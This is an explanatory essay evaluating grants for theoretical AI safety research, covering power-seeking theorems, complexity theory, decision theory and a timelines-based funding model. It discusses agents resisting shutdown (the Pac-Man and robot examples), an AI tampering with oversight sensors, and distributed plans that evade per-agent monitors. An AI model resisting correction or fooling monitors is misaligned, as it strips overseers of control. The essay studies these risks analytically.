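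Turner and colleagues applied the theorem to Pac-Man. Dying ends the game in one final state, whereas a living player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score. The researchers concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

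### What the proof leaves out

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges its main limits. It covers worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and agents that choose perfectly. Real systems rarely meet either condition. Turner and his coauthors wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they had no formal account of when an agent's search for power would take power away from others.

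Even within the theory, gaining power is not always the best action. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often. The first action keeps more outcomes available, but it takes longer to reach most of the valuable ones.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot could shut down in five distinguishable ways, each with its own reward, staying on would be optimal with probability 3/8 instead of 3/4. A modeller might have good reasons to treat shutdown as one state, but those reasons would have to come from outside the theorem.

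Counting rearrangements also treats every reward function in the set as equally relevant. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they might deliberately reward a robot for shutting down when asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it might still be hard to find a reward function that did not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli addressed part of the problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result doesn't require perfect choice, but it does require that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. One of their examples, which doesn't involve rewards, is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B for the other five. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because no setting changes its choice.

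If B is a larger set of outcomes, such as those available to an agent that stays alive, a retargetable agent will end up in B for most settings. According to Turner's announcement on TurnTrout, the extension covers agents that settle for a good enough result, agents that choose better options more often without always choosing the best, and, under some assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also drops the requirement that the agent can observe everything. But it still counts all settings equally, and a training process that strongly favours a few kinds of agent could produce the exceptions much more often than their share of the settings.

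### Turner's case against his own papers

In his thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals it might have would conflict with human goals. But in a retrospective posted on TurnTrout after he defended the thesis, he said he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He had stayed with clearly bounded problems because he enjoyed proving new theorems, whether or not they mattered for alignment. He called AUP "pointless" for aligning highly capable AI, though he was still proud of the experiments.

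Turner's main objection to the power paper was that it treats the reward function as the agent's goal. He came to think that reward instead determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces whatever produced an action. An agent trained to collect coins that always lie at the right-hand end of a level might learn to go right. It would earn reward without having reward, or even coins, as its goal. A theorem about agents that maximise reward would then be a poor guide to how it would behave in other environments.

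Another researcher had told Turner years before that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. Turner had replied that an idealised case was a sensible place to start, as it often is in physics. He later wrote that ignoring this advice was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He added warnings to the paper, and in October 2024 he wrote on TurnTrout that he sometimes fantasised about retracting it to stop it from misleading people about what reinforcement learning produces.

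Turner still thought the 2022 results were informative about agents that choose actions for the sake of some outcome, such as the number of diamonds in the world. The theorems don't show whether training produces such agents.

Some of his colleagues valued the work more than he did. One researcher, who had also given up on impact measures, asked Turner why he wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. Turner answered that it was hard to imagine anyone later saying that alignment might not have been solved without his theorems. That is a very high standard for one paper, but the researcher thought the work might meet it because the theory could help people design systems without dangerous incentives. The researcher had also often sent the power paper to reinforcement learning specialists at DeepMind, and found this formal conference paper a much better reference for them than an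 older, informal essay. But if the paper persuaded specialists by giving them a mistaken picture of training, as Turner feared, its popularity was partly harmful.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Philosophers have since examined whether results like Turner's support the wider argument that AI poses a serious danger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the idea of instrumental convergence and states it more generally than the theorems do. It also finds that the idea often does little to predict behaviour, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option would outrank the rest.

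Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence. He examines several theorems, concentrating on the one by Turner and colleagues, and concludes that none of them establishes that version.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to a similar criticism by Gallow, who argued that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. It tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive against human control without assuming any distribution of goals. But it concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's strength as well as its direction.

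The robot example has the same gap. Staying on is best under 3/4 of reward functions, but that would be the chance of a real robot resisting shutdown only if developers drew rewards at random and training produced perfect agents. Turner's theorems made a vague claim precise enough for critics to identify what it was missing, which is a real contribution, though a smaller one than he suggested in his thesis.

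### How the grant turned out

The work did very well as academic research. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave spotlights to the SafeLife paper in 2020 and the power paper in 2021, and accepted the extension in 2022. Turner had already received the first spotlight when Sempere reviewed the fund's early grants in 2021. Turner counts 281 theorems in his thesis.

The LTFF deserves some of the credit. The power paper acknowledges its support for Turner, along with that of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and CHAI. But Turner would probably have continued without the LTFF's support. He later recalled thinking in 2018 that he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, and he changed supervisors to work on AI safety, regardless of the effect on his funding. The April 2019 grant probably gave him time that he would otherwise have spent teaching, so without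 it he would likely have made slower progress on the same thesis.

Turner wrote in 2024 that his work on low-impact agents had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected robots trained by reinforcement learning, but the field had moved to language models. A language model that understands a request to clean a room seems unlikely to break the vases to finish sooner. He thought attainable utility preservation (AUP) might one day teach AI agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but added that asking them to check might work just as well.

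Other researchers still build on the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces Turner's auxiliary goals with a broader class of scores and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs. This gives a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. It also addresses a weakness of the SafeLife experiments, where the researchers had to set the weight by hand and too high a value left the agent motionless. Seven years after the first paper, AUP was still a useful starting point for research, which is more than Habryka expected but well short of use in deployed systems.

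Habryka's judgement of Turner looks better than his colleagues' enthusiasm for impact measures. After a postdoctoral position at CHAI, Turner received $220,000 from the LTFF in January 2023 for a year of research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, a page by the same grantmaking team, cites his theory of power-seeking as part of an excellent record. By the time of the grant he had turned to experiments, partly because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. That month he found that he could redirect a maze-solving network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. He and his students then used the technique, known as steering vectors, to change the tone and topic of a language model's output, and dozens of papers followed.

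Turner joined Google DeepMind in November 2023 and continued to mentor new researchers. He resigned in 2026 over a Pentagon contract. According to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026), he thought the contract lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), in October he estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years and called for developers to slow their largest training runs.

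## Other grants for mathematical and unconventional ideas

The other six theorists the LTFF funded in 2019 received $170,000 in total. At least one of their grants helped fund a theorem that took six years to appear in a journal and is more about complex systems than AI safety. Searches found no public output from three of the others.

| Recipient | Sum | Proposed subject | How the fund expected to learn the result |
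|---|---|---|---|
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | How living systems survive constant change | Assessment by MIRI researchers |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | What an AI system can and cannot represent | Assessment by MIRI researchers |
| David Girardo | $30,000 | How a mind builds up abstractions and values | Assessment by MIRI researchers |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Complex systems at different scales | A paper, which MIRI researchers would evaluate |
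| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Self-reference and category theory | Regular reports to MIRI researchers |
| Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Agent foundations | A joint paper on decision theory |

Only Siegenfeld and Demski had plans for a particular paper. The other four were to show their work to MIRI, which was not required to publish its opinion. Alex Zhu, who recommended all four, left the fund early in 2020, although Gietelink Oldenziel's money was supposed to last into 2021. An outsider who finds no work by one of these four can't tell whether the person gave up, failed, or did what the fund had asked.

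### Siegenfeld's theorem about scale

Siegenfeld was a fifth-year physics student at MIT when he applied. He wanted better mathematics for describing a system at several levels of detail, and Zhu hoped this would clarify how a mind can model the world at several levels at once. The work led to *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022). Yaneer Bar-Yam supervised Siegenfeld's doctorate and is president of the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI).

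The paper extends Ashby's law of requisite variety, an old principle of control. The law holds that a system needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. A heater that can only be on or off will do badly in a room that sometimes needs cooling. Let X be the state of the system, Y the situation it faces, and H the uncertainty about something in bits. If each state of the system goes with only one situation, then H(Y | X) = 0, and

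H(Y) ≤ H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(X).

The system must therefore have at least as much variety as its surroundings. But a single total can mislead, because variety depends on the scale at which it is measured. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its environment and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate. Measured atom by atom, a gas is more complex than a human being made of the same atoms, but it is less complex at larger scales.

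Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam pair each part of the system, xᵢ, with whatever that part must respond to, yᵢ. The system matches its environment if H(yᵢ | xᵢ) = 0 for every pair. They then cut the system into two pieces, cut one of those again, and continue until every part is separate. Complexity at scale 1 is the information in the whole system. At scale n, it is the information shared by the two pieces that the latest cut separated:

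C(1) = H(X), and C(n) = I(A; B) for the pieces A and B separated by the cut that leaves n pieces.

If the system matches its environment, any group of system parts determines the corresponding group of environmental parts. Two groups in the environment can't share more information than the two system groups that determine them, so the system must be at least as complex as the environment at every scale, provided both are divided into parts in the same way.

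Thermostats in two rooms make a simple case. Suppose each room needs heat half the time.

| | Complexity at scale 1 | Complexity at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The rooms always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Two thermostats that vary independently have the profile in the top row. If the rooms always need heat together, the thermostats satisfy Ashby's original law, because they have two bits and the rooms have one. But they fail at scale 2, where they have zero bits and the rooms have one. If the rooms' needs are independent, a single switch for both rooms fails at scale 1, where it has one bit and the rooms have two. Each row adds up to two bits, one for each room, so more coordination at the larger scale always means less variety at the smaller one.

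Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the same reasoning to government. A uniform national education policy can't suit towns with different needs, while cities acting separately would do a poor job of regulating a corporation that operates in all of them.

The paper also shows that adding a part to a system could reduce its complexity at large scales under an earlier measure that Bar-Yam had helped develop, even though the system had lost no abilities. One example is a system of two independent coin flips and a third part that records whether they agree. The earlier measure gives this system −1 bit at scale 3. An environment that requires responses only from the two coins gets 0 bits at that scale, so a system that matches its environment appears less complex than the environment. The new measure gives the system 2, 1 and 0 bits at the three scales and the environment 2, 0 and 0.

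The new measure's values depend on how the system is divided. Suppose four coins form two pairs, and the coins in each pair always agree. If the first division splits both pairs, the profile is 2, 2, 0, 0, which fits the fact that no more than two coins ever move together. If the first division separates one pair from the other, the profile is 2, 0, 1, 1, which seems to show structure at a scale where there is none. NECSI says one benefit of the framework is that it allows reasoning about effectiveness without arbitrary choices of description. That is fair for the law, which holds for every way of dividing the system, but the complexity at any one scale still depends on the division chosen.

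The law also gives only a necessary condition for success, since a system may have enough complexity at every scale and still respond wrongly every time. This limits what the theorem could do for AI safety, and the paper's discussion of future work doesn't mention AI. The law could perhaps be applied to oversight. If a thousand reviewers each watch one AI agent, they have plenty of small-scale variety but can't respond to a plan spread across all the agents. The law would identify that weakness but wouldn't help anyone recognise the plan.

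The LTFF can claim only part of the credit. The journal version, published in 2025, also acknowledges the US National Science Foundation and the Hertz Foundation, and it extends the supervisor's line of research. It thanks Zhu, who recommended the grant, for helpful discussions. The preprint came out in June 2022, nearly three years after the grant. An evaluator looking two years after the grant would have found Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's 2020 general introduction to complex systems, but not the theorem.

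Siegenfeld finished his doctorate in 2022 and became a postdoctoral researcher. According to *Alex Siegenfeld*, a short biography from ELLIIT, he applies statistical physics to unstable elections, economic development and the spread of disease. *General Complex Systems Principles*, a page from ISERP, a social science institute at Columbia University, lists similar interests and a position at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication. The grant helped produce a theorem and train a researcher, but other people would have to connect the theorem to AI.

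### Three proposals with no public output found

Repeated searches found no public work by Kunapuli or Srinivasan, and a briefer search found none by Girardo. This is weak evidence about what they did, as Sempere learned when he followed up on grants that had seemed to produce nothing.

By November 2019, Tegan McCaslin, the forecasting researcher who received $30,000 in that round, had sent the managers early drafts that were not available online. Some compared evolution with deep learning, and others were about forecasting technology more than ten years ahead. Habryka found them promising enough to recommend a $40,000 renewal, which she received.

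Kunapuli had spent a summer at NECSI, so two of the six grants drew on ideas from the same small institute. He was interested in safe exploration, or how an AI system can try new things without causing a disaster, and in robustness to distributional shift, which is the ability to cope when conditions differ from those in training. Living things face both problems, because a mutation is an experiment that, when it succeeds, changes the conditions for every other species nearby. In his application, which the Long-Term Future Fund quoted, Kunapuli described how an ecosystem might then settle into a new stable state or, more rarely, collapse.

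Learning safety from evolution has two difficulties. We can study only the ecosystems that survived, so they will look sturdier than ecosystems in general. A population of bacteria can also lose nine-tenths of its members to a new poison and recover from the rest, but a society may have only one chance with a very powerful AI. A useful biological principle would have to explain how an individual avoids fatal mistakes, as well as how a population survives them. Kunapuli's proposal concerned both organisms and ecosystems, so he could have looked for either kind of principle.

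Srinivasan wanted proofs about what an AI system can represent, given its design and training. A textbook result shows what such a proof looks like. A simple artificial neuron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b will make it switch on exactly when the inputs differ:

- To be on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0.
- To be off for (0, 0), it needs b ≤ 0.
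- Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, and the neuron is also on for (1, 1).

This is the kind of guarantee Srinivasan wanted, and it holds however long anyone trains the neuron. It is also fragile, because a network with two more neurons can do the task easily. The larger the network, the less its design rules out. Zhu's AlphaGo example works because the program deals only with Go. Human writing describes coups and frauds, so a guarantee that a language model trained on it can't represent a plan to seize power is implausible. A theory for such models would have to establish what training makes likely, which is much harder than proving that a design rules something out.

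Srinivasan had some relevant experience. He had worked on image classification at MIT before dropping out. He had also worked on a method that, according to Zhu, others later published independently as a top paper at a leading machine learning conference. He then spent two years managing six engineers at the company he and Zhu founded.

Girardo's plan is the hardest of the three to assess. He described it as a research agenda "rigorously connecting the internal and external views of value synthesis", but the fund's report doesn't define value synthesis. The phrase suggests comparing how a mind's values form from its own point of view with how an observer would describe that process. Zhu explained that Girardo was looking for the basic elements of hierarchical abstractions, as when a mind recognises edges, then eyes, then a face. Zhu called this direction "very promising", a slightly stronger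 phrase than he used for the other two, but he didn't give an example of a question that Girardo might answer.

For $30,000, the most realistic outcome of any of these projects was probably a good negative result. If Srinivasan had found that useful limits disappear in large networks, or Kunapuli had found that biological robustness depends on expendable individuals, a few pages explaining why could have saved other researchers months of work. But the fund required recipients only to submit progress reports, not to publish anything, so few people may ever have learned what the projects found.

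### Self-reference and the foundations of choice

Gietelink Oldenziel proposed to study self-reference with type theory, topos theory and category theory, branches of mathematics that describe structures by how they relate to one another. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhu thought this could lead to significant progress on MIRI's research agenda. Self-reference matters to that agenda because an agent that is part of the world may have to reason about itself, or about another agent that is reasoning about it.

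A standard theorem shows both the problem and the attraction of category theory. Suppose every program gives a yes-or-no answer about every program, including itself, and write T(a, b) for program a's answer about program b. Now define a contrary program whose answer about any program b is the opposite of T(b, b). If this program is somewhere on the list, call it c. Its answer about itself must then satisfy

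T(c, c) = the opposite of T(c, c),

which is impossible. The contrary program can't be on the list, so no list can contain every possible way of answering.

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem generalises the argument by replacing "the opposite of" with any rule f for changing one answer into another. If the list is complete, T(c, c) = f(T(c, c)), so every rule must leave at least one answer unchanged. The same short proof works in many mathematical settings.

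The theorem also suggests a way to avoid this problem, which is to let programs answer with probabilities. The opposite of p is then 1 − p, so 50% is its own opposite. More generally, any continuous rule for changing one probability into another leaves some probability unchanged. The problem returns if the rule isn't continuous. For example, if a program does something whenever the predicted chance of its doing so is below 50%, and refuses otherwise, no prediction about it can be exactly right. An AI judging whether its successor is safe could face the same problem if the successor's behaviour depends on the judgement.

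The theorem is much older than the grant, and Gietelink Oldenziel's task was to find out whether tools like it could answer new questions about agents. He had better conditions for this than most independent researchers, because MIRI's researchers were to give him regular feedback after his internship there. The LTFF was also interested in category theory more generally, and in November 2019 it gave $50,000 to the Topos Institute for a meeting of leading applied category theorists. Habryka had heard from various alignment researchers that parts of category theory were useful for certain technical problems.

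Demski's more concrete plan was to finish "Helpful Foundations", a paper that had begun in discussions at a MIRI summer programme in 2018. It was meant to show, from weaker assumptions than existing proofs use, that an agent with reasonable preferences must behave as though it had probabilities and utilities. A very rough draft existed when he applied.

The argument begins with an agent that knows which world it is in and has preferences among its actions there. If those preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions, a number can represent the utility of each action in that world. The agent then has to choose without knowing which world is the real one. Suppose it is deciding what to take on a walk:

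| Action | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a raincoat | 4 | 7 |

Neither of the other actions is better than the raincoat in both worlds. But an agent that takes the umbrella three times out of four, and nothing the rest of the time, averages 4.5 in the rain and 7 when it is dry. That policy is better than the raincoat in one world and no worse in the other, which economists call a Pareto improvement, so the agent should never choose the raincoat.

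The Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics, implies that in a case like this one, any choice that can't be improved on in every respect is best for some set of weights on the worlds. The umbrella is best if rain has a weight of at least 40%, taking nothing is best if rain has a weight of at most 40%, and the raincoat is never best. An agent that avoids obvious waste therefore acts as if it had assigned a probability to rain, although nobody assumed that it had one.

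Demski thought this theorem was strong enough to let him and his coauthors drop at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. That would be an improvement, because each axiom is an assumption that an actual agent might not satisfy.

One objection is that the weights may not be beliefs. The axioms don't fix the scale of utility in each world, so one could double all the numbers in the rain column without changing the agent's preferences there. The umbrella would then be best at any weight of 25% or more, so a different weight would explain the same behaviour. An observer who wanted to learn an AI's beliefs from its choices would need a further assumption to separate those beliefs from how much it cares about each world. The objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that a sensible agent acts as if it had some combination of the two.

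### Later grants and theory closer to trained models

Later grants are harder to follow because public payout reports became optional for recipients. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced this change in *July 2021*, a report on a round of 18 grants worth $982,469.

The public summary of Alex Altair's $8,000 grant, for example, gives only its subject, a framework of optimisation. People often measure optimisation by how unlikely an outcome would be by chance. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so putting a shuffled pack into a particular order counts as about 226 bits of optimisation. But a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also reaches a small target from many starting points, and nobody would say that it was trying to. A good framework would explain how a person sorting cards differs from the ball, or show that the difference matters less than it seems to. Either answer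 could be useful, since people worry about AI systems that push the world towards particular outcomes.

Zachary Furman's $40,000 grant, a borderline case in the count of theoretical grants, paid for work on singular learning theory, which researchers can test on trained networks. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. The settings with the lowest error often form long valleys or more complicated shapes, whereas classical statistics usually assumes a single best setting, with error rising in every direction around it.

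The theory measures the size of the region of settings that work nearly as well as the best one. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w². The settings with an error below 0.0001 cover a width of 0.02. If the error is w⁴ instead, they cover a width of 0.2, ten times as much. In the simplest cases, the region's size is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the permitted error and λ is called the learning coefficient. Here λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means a larger region.

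A Bayesian learner, which updates probabilities in the mathematically ideal way, weighs this room against accuracy. After n examples, it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average error per example. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 5, while a precise one has L = 0 and λ = 20. After 10,000 examples the crude solution scores about 146 and the precise one about 184, so the learner prefers the crude one. After 20,000 examples the scores are about 250 and 198, and the preference has reversed. The two solutions change places at around 14,400 examples, although each score changes smoothly.

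This suggests that a model's internal structure could change abruptly during learning, which would matter to anyone relying on safety tests done before the change. However, the formula describes an ideal learner given more and more data. Developers train real networks by making many small adjustments to one set of parameters, which need not lead to the ideal learner's solution, so researchers have to test whether the theory's predictions hold for real networks.

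This work can be tested, which is an advantage over most of the 2019 projects. A researcher can estimate a learning coefficient during training and find out within weeks whether it changes when the network's behaviour does. Furman also had colleagues in Melbourne who could check his work. A definition of value synthesis can't be tested this way, so its author depends much more on the opinions of a few readers.

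### Company, money and feedback

Some people who received grants in 2019 said in their applications that they did not want to work entirely alone. McCaslin was looking for senior researchers to work with or under, and expected her choice of topics to depend on whom she found. Joe Collman, who received $10,000 to learn about AI safety and study debate between AI systems as a safety method, described a solo project with guidance from David Krueger, an established researcher. Neither grant was for conceptual theory in the sense used here, but theorists need someone who can spot mistakes at least as much.

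Sören Mindermann was a doctoral student at Oxford with a stipend of about £15,000 a year. He wrote that economising on food and transport, waiting longer for health care and spending time comparing prices made him less productive. He asked for three or four years of support, and the LTFF gave him $36,982, which it expected to last about two years.

When Habryka recommended McCaslin's first grant, he wrote that people without savings quickly enter an "emergency mode", in which they have to put short-term income ahead of building skills and thinking about what to do next. A six-month grant can cause this too, because the recipient has to start looking for the next grant well before finishing the work. This is a particular problem in theoretical research, where researchers may spend the first few months finding out that the question was badly posed.

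In the discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grants, Habryka considered the EA Hotel as another way to support such people. The hotel, in Blackpool, an English seaside town with cheap housing, gave people a place to live while they worked on projects related to effective altruism. He thought this safety net would make people more willing to take risks and have unconventional ideas, and he leaned towards paying for a year of its costs. But he feared that young, dedicated residents might come under the influence of people who would abuse their trust, and that the group could become cut off from everyone else. Living with other researchers would relieve loneliness but would not necessarily provide good criticism.

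Siegenfeld had the most support of the six theorists and depended least on his LTFF grant, which was the smallest at $20,000. He had a supervisor who became his coauthor, a university department and two other funders. He produced the clearest published result, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the support made the difference, since he also had a subject with established methods and a paper already in mind.

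## Whether slow theoretical work is worth funding when timelines are short

A theory that takes ten years to finish is no help if people build dangerously powerful AI in five. A funder should therefore choose such a theory over a two-year experiment only if they expect the theory to be more valuable. It needs to be about 1.3 times as valuable if there is an even chance that powerful AI will arrive within 20 years, and about three times as valuable if there is an even chance within five.

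### A simple model

These figures come from multiplying three quantities:

expected value = p × v × s

Here p is the chance that the researchers would succeed with as much time as they needed, and v is how much good the result would do if people used it. s is the chance that the project finishes before the deadline, after which the result can no longer affect how people build or control powerful AI.

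Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes. If there is an even chance that it arrives within M years, a project lasting T years finishes in time with probability

s = 2^(−T/M).

| Median deadline (M) | Chance of the deadline each year | Ten-year project finishes in time | Two-year project finishes in time | Multiple the longer project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
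| 50 years | 1.4% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The multiple, 2^(8/M), is how many times as large p × v must be for the ten-year project to match the two-year one. It depends only on M and the eight-year difference between the projects.

Forecasts have moved from the top of this table towards the bottom. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years until human-level AI to about five within a five-year period. In 2019, Ozzie Gooen gave a planning horizon of 10 to 30 years, which is close to the middle row. A slow project that was a reasonable choice then might not be one now, even if the research hasn't changed.

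The multiple compares whole projects, and longer projects usually cost more. If both projects cost the same per year, the ten-year project costs five times as much, so with a five-year median it needs to be about 15 times as valuable to do as much good per dollar. In practice, a funder would rarely commit to ten years. The LTFF mostly paid theorists for six months or a year at a time and could stop funding them if the work went badly.

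Even so, a multiple of three does not necessarily rule out a slow project. Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His list of long-term projects that people may undervalue includes foundational research.

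### Less tidy deadlines

Nobody knows the median, and uncertainty about it strengthens the case for slow projects. Suppose a funder thinks medians of five and 20 years are equally likely. The ten-year project then has a 0.48 probability of finishing in time and the two-year project 0.85, so the shorter project is about 1.8 times as likely to finish in time. That ratio is below the midpoint between 1.3 and 3.0, the ratios for medians of 20 and five years, because about three-quarters of the ten-year project's chance of finishing in time comes from the possibility that the median is 20 years.

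Actual forecasts are also very spread out. Ord's median is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than 100 years away. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and the same median, that probability would be about 0.3%.

People also disagree about what the deadline is. *Timelines to what?* (2026) argues that planners should consider when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since many may come after AI reaches a given level of ability. It uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who places 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. It then adjusts these figures for leverage, or how much one person's work is likely to matter. Work aimed at the period before 2029 counts three times as much as work aimed at the next eight years, and work aimed at the period after 2036 counts a third as much.

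The table applies these estimates to a project finishing at the end of 2028 and one finishing at the end of 2036. It also includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Ord breaks that forecast down by presidential term.

| Estimate | Still ahead after 2028 | Still ahead after 2036 | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's forecast of AI as good as top human experts | 72% | 24% | 3.0 |
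| Greenblatt's estimate of when decisions matter | 85% | 40% | 2.1 |
| The same estimate, adjusted for leverage | 56% | 13% | 4.4 |

Kokotajlo's forecast gives the same multiple as the simple model with a five-year median. The choice of leverage weights matters more than the choice between his forecast and Greenblatt's, and by the essay's own account its weights may be completely wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives some reasons to doubt them. If AI takes longer, people working on safety will have more money and a better conceptual understanding to build on. The note estimates that efforts to reduce the risk of an AI takeover have the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. Leverage is highest at the short end of that range for researchers who can start now and at the long end for funders.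 A grantmaker might therefore have more reason than a researcher to care about slow projects.

### Benefits before the theory is finished

Part of a theory's value may arrive before it is finished, though the simple model assigns an unfinished theory no value. Within months, Joar Skalse's paper on AI goals that differ from what developers intended had changed how Habryka thought. If a ten-year project delivers a fifth of its value after two years and the rest at the end, the multiple with a five-year median falls from 3.0 to about 2.2.

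Unfinished work might also be useful to AI systems that do research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could direct those systems towards a promising question, and that without an agenda people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement. If AI can recover half the value of any project interrupted by the deadline, the multiple drops to about 1.4. If it can recover only a tenth, the multiple is about 2.4.

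Some readers of the essay were less hopeful than Nesov. One estimated that short timelines make such research ten times less useful, and worried that a mistaken theory could lead future AI researchers to entrench the mistake. Another pointed out that someone must decide to devote computing power to the agenda, so a theorist ignored by the leading laboratories may have nobody to hand it to. A third replied that outsiders could use publicly available models themselves. But outsiders may be too slow if the laboratories keep their best models or most of their computing power for their own work.

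Theory can also help experimenters decide what to look for, as singular learning theory does by identifying a quantity to measure during training. T should then include the time needed for the experiments, so three years of theory followed by two years of tests counts as five years. Ord's earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project (2014) lists this kind of dependence, which he calls serial depth, among the considerations that affect when work is most valuable. If each step has to wait for the one before, a funder can't make up for a late start by hiring more people.

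Finally, a grant may be worthwhile because it helps the researcher do valuable work later. Alex Turner, for example, lost confidence in his theory but later worked on steering vectors. This is a good reason to fund capable people, but a weaker reason to fund theory, because running experiments also trains researchers. Turner might have reached his later work sooner if he had started with neural networks.

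### Wentworth's case for harder problems

Wentworth thinks most quick projects would do little good even if their results arrived in time. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that researchers mostly choose problems because they are easy, when they should work on those that could decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

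He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob studies debate between AI systems and gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. It is much easier to see that Bob has produced something than to measure whether he has made humanity safer. After enough such decisions, most of the field is working on easy problems.

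Wentworth thinks people also flinch from hard problems. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason the easier work is useful.

The story of Alice and Bob applies to the LTFF, which renewed grants when recipients had made strong progress. Evan Hubinger's idea of giving proven researchers "a sort of tenure" would protect people who spend years on a hard problem, but it would also protect people who are stuck, and a manager may not be able to tell them apart. A reader who agreed with much of the essay raised the same difficulty. If good work shows no visible results for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund or to persuade anyone else to pay.

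Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He thinks they are more likely to see a way into the hard problems because they can borrow mathematical tools from other subjects. He admits that his account of Alice and Bob would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. He mostly assumes they are not, and refers readers to other essays for the argument.

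One later reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritising. A project that would be enormously valuable if it succeeded is still a poor investment if its chance of success is close to zero, and Alice left because she thought her project's chance was. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS.

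Another critic compared the essay with earlier attacks on neural networks, which some language researchers had dismissed as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, yet the approach behind it led to far more capable systems. The critic thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, might turn out the same way. Wentworth largely agreed in his reply on LessWrong. He thought interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have.

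If interpretability also needs decades to reach the core problems, it should not count as a two-year project, and theory's slowness is less of a disadvantage. But researchers can use some findings about current models long before they fully understand those models.

The essay also annoyed some theorists. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whom the LTFF had funded in 2019, answered with a parody accusing Wentworth of dismissing work he had not followed closely. Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that the essay praises. He still considered mathematical alignment research neglected and possibly crucial, but accepted that it might come too late or never produce useful results, and that more practical methods might succeed instead.

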